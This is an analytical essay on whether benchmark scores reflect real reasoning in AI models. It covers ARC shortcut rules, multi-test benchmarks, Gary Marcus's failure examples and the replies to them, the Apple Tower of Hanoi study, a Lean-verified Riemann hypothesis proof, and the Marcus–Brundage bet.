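In one task, the input is a row of colored cells and the output is a single cell. A human participant wrote, "Select the colour that is in the middle of the input." Claude's rule was to find the colors that appear least often, sort them by their code numbers, and return the second smallest. It produced the right grid. The rule works on a row with the codes 2, 5, 7, because each color appears once and the second smallest code, 5, is in the middle. But if the row is 5, 2, 7, the middle cell is 2 and the rule still returns 5. The code numbers are arbitrary labels that people looking at colored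 squares never see.

A model might invent its stated rule after producing the grid. The team checked for this and found that the rule matched the grid in over 90% of cases, including cases where both were wrong. The rules are therefore useful evidence, although a model could also work out a grid by other means and then describe it accurately.

A preliminary experiment with GPT-5.2 supports the suspicion about code numbers more directly. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&", which leaves every puzzle logically the same. On ARC, GPT-5.2 fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. They attribute the drop to training on ARC puzzles in the standard format. Punctuation may also be harder for a model to read, but under either explanation the ordinary score depended on notation that should not matter.

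The gap between o3's 27% and people's 7% is uncertain because the team couldn't classify 19% of the human rules behind correct grids. Leaving those rules out raises the human figure to 9%. If all of them were bad, which is unlikely, it would be 26%, about the same as o3's. Across all 480 tasks, o3 gave a correct grid with the intended rule 55% of the time. People did so at least 54% of the time, or about 67% if their unclassifiable rules were like the others. So people probably did better, but how much better is uncertain.

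People also saw pictures while the models saw digits, and nobody has tested whether people given digits would take the same shortcuts. Beger and colleagues answer that they are criticizing the inference from scores to humanlike abstraction, and that others drew this inference from scores on the same digit format. That is a good defense of their criticism, but it doesn't make the comparison with people fair. The models' rules also vary between attempts. When o3 tried 48 of the tasks three times, its rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54% of cases, so an unintended rule on one attempt doesn't show that the model can't find the intended one.

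When the tasks were presented as images, scores based on the output grids underrated the models instead of overrating them. With code tools, o3 produced 29.2% of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the tasks. Gemini got 5.8% of the grids and 23.5% of the rules. The models often got the size of a grid wrong or put an object slightly out of place, so they failed tasks whose rule they had understood. Piaget may have similarly underrated babies who didn't search for a hidden toy.

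All three models date from 2025 and better ones have replaced them, so the study doesn't show how often the current best models use such shortcuts. It is still good evidence that a score can overstate or understate a model's ability.

### Five uses of one rule

A person who has understood a rule can usually do more with it than answer one kind of question. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, published in September, turned this into a benchmark. Suppose the rule of a puzzle is to cut out whatever lies inside the largest rectangle. As well as solving the puzzle in the normal way, the model has to:

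- write a program that applies the rule to any grid
- judge which of five new pairs of grids follow the rule
- invent a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an output to a possible input

The model passes a puzzle only if it passes all five tests, each of which starts in a fresh conversation. The team used 400 public ARC puzzles, then 50 new ones of its own.

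| Model | Normal ARC score | All five tests | Expected if the tests were independent | All five, new puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 58% | 40% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% | 30% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 47% | 34% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% | 8% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% | 20% | 2% |

Part of the fall from 63–89% to 21–58% is arithmetic. A model that passes each of five independent tests 85% of the time passes all five only 44% of the time (0.85⁵). Every model did better than independence predicts, because it tended to pass several tests on easy puzzles and fail several on hard ones. If a model either had a rule completely or didn't have it at all, it would pass all five tests about as often as it passed the hardest one, which for GPT-5.4 would be 74% of the time. Its actual 47% is closer to the 34% it would score if the tests were independent,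 so passing one test is weaker evidence of passing the others than we might expect.

To check further for real inconsistency, Beger, Yi and Mitchell took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test and compared giving it five different tests with giving it one test five times. GPT-5.4 failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with different tests and in 20.2% with the repeated test. Without the test that asks for a new pair, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%, so most of the difference came from that test.

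The other check compares a model's answers with its own program. When the program was correct and the answer to another test was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time on the public puzzles. A low figure was almost guaranteed, because a correct program and a wrong answer must disagree unless the program has a flaw that nobody caught. The team nonetheless treats the figure as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have correctly written down.

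GPT-5.4's inconsistency is real but fairly modest. After writing a correct program, it invented 639 new pairs, of which 113 were wrong. About 77 of those, or 12% of the total, contradicted its own program. When it only had to judge whether a given pair followed the rule, it contradicted its program about 2% of the time. People who know a rule make slips too, but we can't say whether they would make fewer here, because no formal group of people has taken the five tests.

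The models mostly ran at low reasoning effort, which probably matters a good deal. Claude's result on all five tests fell from 38% to 22% when its thinking budget was removed, and a higher effort setting might well have improved its result.

On the 50 new puzzles, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time. Normal scores also fell, from 84% to 31% for GPT-5.4, so the extra tests don't fully explain the low pass rates. At least some models had probably trained on the public puzzles. The new puzzles also seem harder, by the team's own estimate, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations. The team kept a new puzzle if at least one colleague other than its author could solve it in the normal way, which is weak evidence that people find it easy.

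A more dependable result is that the normal score misrepresents how models differ. Claude led Kimi by 24 points on normal ARC, but they were practically level on all five tests. Someone who wanted a model that could use a rule in several ways would have learned very little from the usual ranking.

### Whether an unusual rule is a defect

Sorting rules into intended and unintended ones takes judgment. Testing each rule on many inputs avoids the need for that judgment, because a rule that works by coincidence will usually fail on at least one of them. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates puzzles on ConceptARC's 16 concepts and used it to make 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test inputs.

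The best open-weight model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the inputs right. It solved at least one input on 93% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23%. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have solved all ten on about 1% of the puzzles. If it had solved every input when it knew the rule and none when it didn't, that figure would have been about 63%. On many puzzles, then, it seems to have found a method that worked for only some inputs. Faulty puzzles can't explain most of this, since at least one model solved all ten inputs on 69% of the puzzles.

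Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations, the numbers a model computes as it reads a puzzle. In Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles that call for the same operation, such as recoloring or moving an object, tended to have similar representations even when they looked different. A puzzle's representation was closer to that of a puzzle with the same operation than to that of one with a different operation in up to 73% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. Restricting the comparison to puzzles that looked similar lowered this only to 72%. Grouping puzzles by ConceptARC's own concepts instead gave 64.5%.

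This is some evidence that the models do more than match surface patterns. They seem to form abstractions, though not quite the ones the puzzle designers intended. But the evidence is a correlation, and nobody has yet altered these representations to see whether the answers change.

An unusual abstraction can still be a good one. In one example from Beger and colleagues, Gemini decided what lay outside a shape by checking whether the neighboring background connected to the edge of the grid. They count this as an unintended rule because it replaces the idea of containment with a search for a path. But many programmers would define "outside" this way, and the definition works for closed shapes of any size. Claude's rule for the middle color, by contrast, can be broken by rearranging three cells.

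Beger and colleagues accept that unhumanlike reasoning can be an advantage, for example in finding patterns in protein sequences that people have missed. They are concerned about systems that have to work alongside people and explain themselves. In that setting, even a reliable rule can cause trouble if nobody can follow it, but a rule that stops working on the next input is a more serious defect. A test with ten inputs can detect this failure without anyone deciding whether the rule is humanlike.

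## What failures and solved problems show about ability

Marcus also looks for simple questions that a widely praised model gets wrong. He argues that a system with the ability its scores suggest wouldn't make such mistakes, and this argument doesn't depend on flaws in any benchmark.

In January 2020 Marcus tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that continued whatever text a user typed. When he wrote that he had put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. For four plates with one cookie each, it gave a total of 24 cookies. His article in The Gradient, *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, concluded that predicting words is not the same as understanding them, and that researchers should consider other approaches.

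GPT-3, about a hundred times larger, followed that May. In August, Marcus and Davis (2020) published six of its failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator*. In one prompt, a thirsty person with a bad cold accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice, can't smell anything, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis thought it was copying the way such stories usually end, without inferring that grape juice is a drink. GPT-3 answered correctly when the prompt became a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, but they pointed out that users can't know in advance which wording will work.

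### When the next model gets them right

In *My Bet*, Scott Alexander (2022), a psychiatrist and blogger, gave questions from both lists to a newer version of GPT-3. He scored it between five and seven out of nine on the GPT-2 questions and four and a half out of six on the GPT-3 questions. This time the model had the person with the cold take a sip to find out whether grape juice ruins the taste of cranberry juice. Alexander also tried a similar new example with each question and found no sign that OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand.

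Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made the same objection in February 2025. Marcus had asked ChatGPT for a table of every US state with its population, area and median household income, and it had left some states out. But Marcus had used the free version, which ran the older GPT-4o. Todd gave the same request to o1, a reasoning model available for $20 a month, and got all 50 states. He also complained more broadly that each new model had correctly answered most of the questions the previous one got wrong, while Marcus kept drawing the same conclusion from new failures.

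Marcus had already replied to Alexander in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022). He accepted that newer models had solved some of his examples and were more likely to get any given question right. But he saw no reason to think they had fixed what he considers the underlying problem, that language models have no model of the world. He thought they did better because they had more text to match patterns against, so he expected them to fail on new questions of the same kinds.

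Davis also noticed a bias in the retest. Alexander had used only questions that the older models got wrong, so he couldn't detect any that the newer model had started to get wrong. These models often answer the same question differently on different tries, so a model can seem to improve by chance. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting each question right. If we retest it on the questions it failed, it will seem to have learned about 60% of them.

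Luck is a poor explanation for the improvement on the first list, though. GPT-2 scored about 21% on a small benchmark Marcus had made, and at that rate a second try would fix about two of the nine questions. The improvement on the GPT-3 list is more doubtful. When Davis reran the full set of questions from 2020, he found much less improvement, and some answers had become worse.

Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting full access. Alexander declined the bet in *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling* because he expected them to succeed. Both sides predict such failures, so finding another can't settle the argument.

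A better test would measure how often models fail on unpublished questions. Someone could write a few hundred questions about physical and social reasoning, keep them private, and give each new model a random sample. Scores should rise on both Marcus's published lists and the private questions if the models are getting better at this kind of reasoning, but only on the published lists if companies are just patching known examples. Alexander's new examples were a very small version of this test, and the results favored real improvement.

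Alexander also gave Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with GPT-3's 63%. He took this as a reason to doubt that such mistakes reveal a missing faculty, since adults have the same kind of brain as children and do better. He gave a 66% chance that by 2030 some language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning, for example by beating a ten-year-old at it. Marcus wrote that he could retire if language models on their own ever stopped being weak at understanding the physical and psychological world. Both claims are about how often models fail, so the private questions would test them.

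The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker took a position that is harder to test. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, he doubted that larger models would stop making these blunders, but added that even if they did, it wouldn't show that they were approaching general intelligence. But he can't treat the blunders as evidence against general intelligence without accepting their disappearance as at least some evidence for it.

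### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025 Marcus discussed a study with much better controls than his own lists. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks in order of size. The solver must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

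The standard method is to move all the disks except the largest to the spare peg, move the largest, and then move the others on top of it. The same method works for a taller stack, but it requires more care because each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31, seven take 127 and eight take 255.

The team allowed each model up to 64,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words), analyzed 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and checked every move with a simulator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. Marcus reports in *A knockout blow for LLMs?* that it solved fewer than 80% of the seven-disk puzzles and almost none with eight. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models' accuracy collapsed, the models also used fewer tokens for thinking, although they had plenty left. Giving them the algorithm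 in the prompt didn't help.

Errors that accumulate at a steady rate wouldn't produce such a sharp drop. If every move carried the same small risk of error and Claude solved seven disks 80% of the time, it should have solved eight disks, which take about twice as many moves, 64% of the time (0.8²).

Marcus called the result "truly embarrassing" because an AI program had solved the puzzle in 1957. He saw it as support for an argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks generalize within the range of their training examples but tend to fail outside it.

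Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blames the design of the study. At about ten tokens per move, a 13-disk solution takes about 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit. But an eight-disk solution takes about 2,600, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit. He suggests that the models cut their answers short, as one did when it wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some failures on large puzzles, but not why Claude went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks after getting past move 100 with 10.

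Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran few trials. Marcus, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, answered that models can retrieve such code from the web. He compared them to a student who uses software on a calculus exam and so doesn't show an understanding of calculus. His reply is fair, because the program is a textbook exercise that a model could easily produce by approximate retrieval. But a student who knows the method could also make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves, so a mistake doesn't show a lack of understanding.

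Lawsen's best objection concerns River Crossing, another of the puzzles. Several actors, each with an agent, must cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three, but the study counted these puzzles as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms the mistake, and *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a follow-up that used only the Tower of Hanoi to avoid this problem.

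Marcus didn't answer this objection directly. He doubted that any of the four puzzles was perfect, but thought that together they agreed with dozens of earlier results. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he also pointed out that Lawsen's comment, written largely by Claude, had begun as a joke and contained mathematical errors. Lawsen has since corrected some of the errors, and the comment's origins don't change the fact that some of the puzzles are impossible. But those puzzles don't account for all of Claude 3.7's failures, since it also failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

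Marcus raised the objection that many people fail with eight disks too. He answered that artificial general intelligence should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer. That is a reasonable goal, but it is a different standard from the one we apply to people. By that standard, the study is good evidence that these models were unreliable at long, exact procedures. It is much weaker evidence that they couldn't reason, because we wouldn't conclude that about a person who made the same mistakes.

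That same month, Marcus approvingly quoted a software engineer who had called language models "decent solvers of already solved problems". By the end of 2026, language models had solved some famous open problems.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. Mathematicians knew that the function's important zeros all lie in a strip of width 1, and Riemann thought it very probable that they all lie on the strip's center line. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that AI had already proved that none is more than 3/8 from that line. The new proof shows that they all lie on it, and does the same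 for a larger family of functions.

The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step follows logically from earlier ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library have verified the proof.

Most of the ways a benchmark score can mislead don't apply here. Claude can't have memorized the proof, because none existed before. Lean checks every step, so there is no answer key that could contain errors, and elegant writing can't hide a gap. Even a shortcut is harmless, because any argument that passes every check is a proof. People do have to make sure that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, but the statement is a tiny part of the text. The proof may well recombine known techniques, as human proofs do.

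Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on whether AI companies publicize whichever famous problems suit their systems. Yudkowsky argues that this was a reasonable suspicion about earlier results but not about this one, because people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the problem to watch.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight, and that this one doesn't. Marcus likewise notes that it runs to 250,000 pages and has yielded no general lessons so far. This is a serious complaint about the proof's value to mathematicians, but it has little bearing on ability, because no one who had tried before had found any proof, even one that nobody can follow.

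### What Marcus concludes from the proofs

Marcus had set out his position six weeks earlier, after OpenAI published hundreds of solutions to open problems, produced by an unreleased model. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) complained on October 7 that OpenAI had not disclosed its procedure, the model's architecture, or how often the system failed. He wrote that the system might be a real step toward general intelligence or a clever use of Lean and synthetic data "with no generality whatsoever."

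The worry about Lean is sensible because a company can have a model attempt a huge number of mathematical problems, use Lean to check the attempts, and train the model on the successful ones. Nobody has a comparable checker for legal advice or management, so the same training may not improve the model much in those areas. The missing failure rate also matters, since 300 solutions from 400 attempts would be far more impressive than 300 from 40,000.

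But Marcus's conclusion that we have "zero idea" how well the result generalizes outside mathematics is too strong if we also consider OpenAI's public models. GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score on unpublished physics problems, and Lean doesn't check that kind of work. Those problems had definite answers, though, so the score is only weak evidence of how well the model handles work without definite answers.

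In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing". He emphasized that Alpöge had guided the models for months, and judged that current AI couldn't have done it alone. He argued that if general intelligence had arrived, the models wouldn't have needed a mathematician to guide them.

Alpöge's role is a good reason not to give Claude all the credit. Lean can establish that a theorem is true but not who deserves credit for it. Scientific American describes similar uncertainty about the origins of an AI result on the equations of fluid motion that September. The argument about general intelligence is less convincing, because human mathematicians also rely on advisers and collaborators.

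Human guidance also seems to have mattered much less in another case. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in computer science that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. Anthropic then posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

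### Longer tasks and uneven ability

Some of the failure rates that Marcus asks for do exist for software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

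This is good evidence that models can keep long pieces of work on track, which is roughly what the Apple study found them unable to do. But the tasks are largely software, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. That figure is also for a 50% success rate, which is far below what most employers would accept, and it doesn't show how much shorter the tasks must be before a model almost never fails.

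Mitchell calls this mixture of strengths and failures "jagged intelligence," which is also the title of her June 2026 essay in *The Yale Review*. In people, abilities tend to go together, so anyone who proved a famous theorem could presumably also count cookies. A jagged system can find a proof and still get easy questions wrong, so success or failure at one task doesn't show whether it can do the other.

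Mitchell's examples can go out of date as quickly as Marcus's. She has used a word problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Some earlier models subtracted the five small ones from the total. When a reader tried the problem on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model ignored the size of the kiwis and correctly answered 190. A list of failures is therefore a poor guide to what the next model will get wrong, even if its abilities are just as uneven.

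### The bet with Miles Brundage

At the end of 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Its terms give a fairly clear idea of what evidence Marcus would accept. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, as judged by a panel. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description. Three others are much harder: writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, and making Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries. AI can miss only two tasks, so Brundage can't win unless it does at least one of those three.

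Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if Brundage wins the bet, and Brundage gives $20,000 if Marcus wins. Those stakes favor Marcus unless AI has more than about a 91% chance of success, so he could accept the bet without much confidence that AI would fail.

The deadline is still a year away. One task is to turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check, and models that help write millions of lines of Lean are probably close to doing this. The judges might also count a result like the Riemann proof as a Nobel-caliber discovery, but they would first have to decide how much of it was Alpöge's work.
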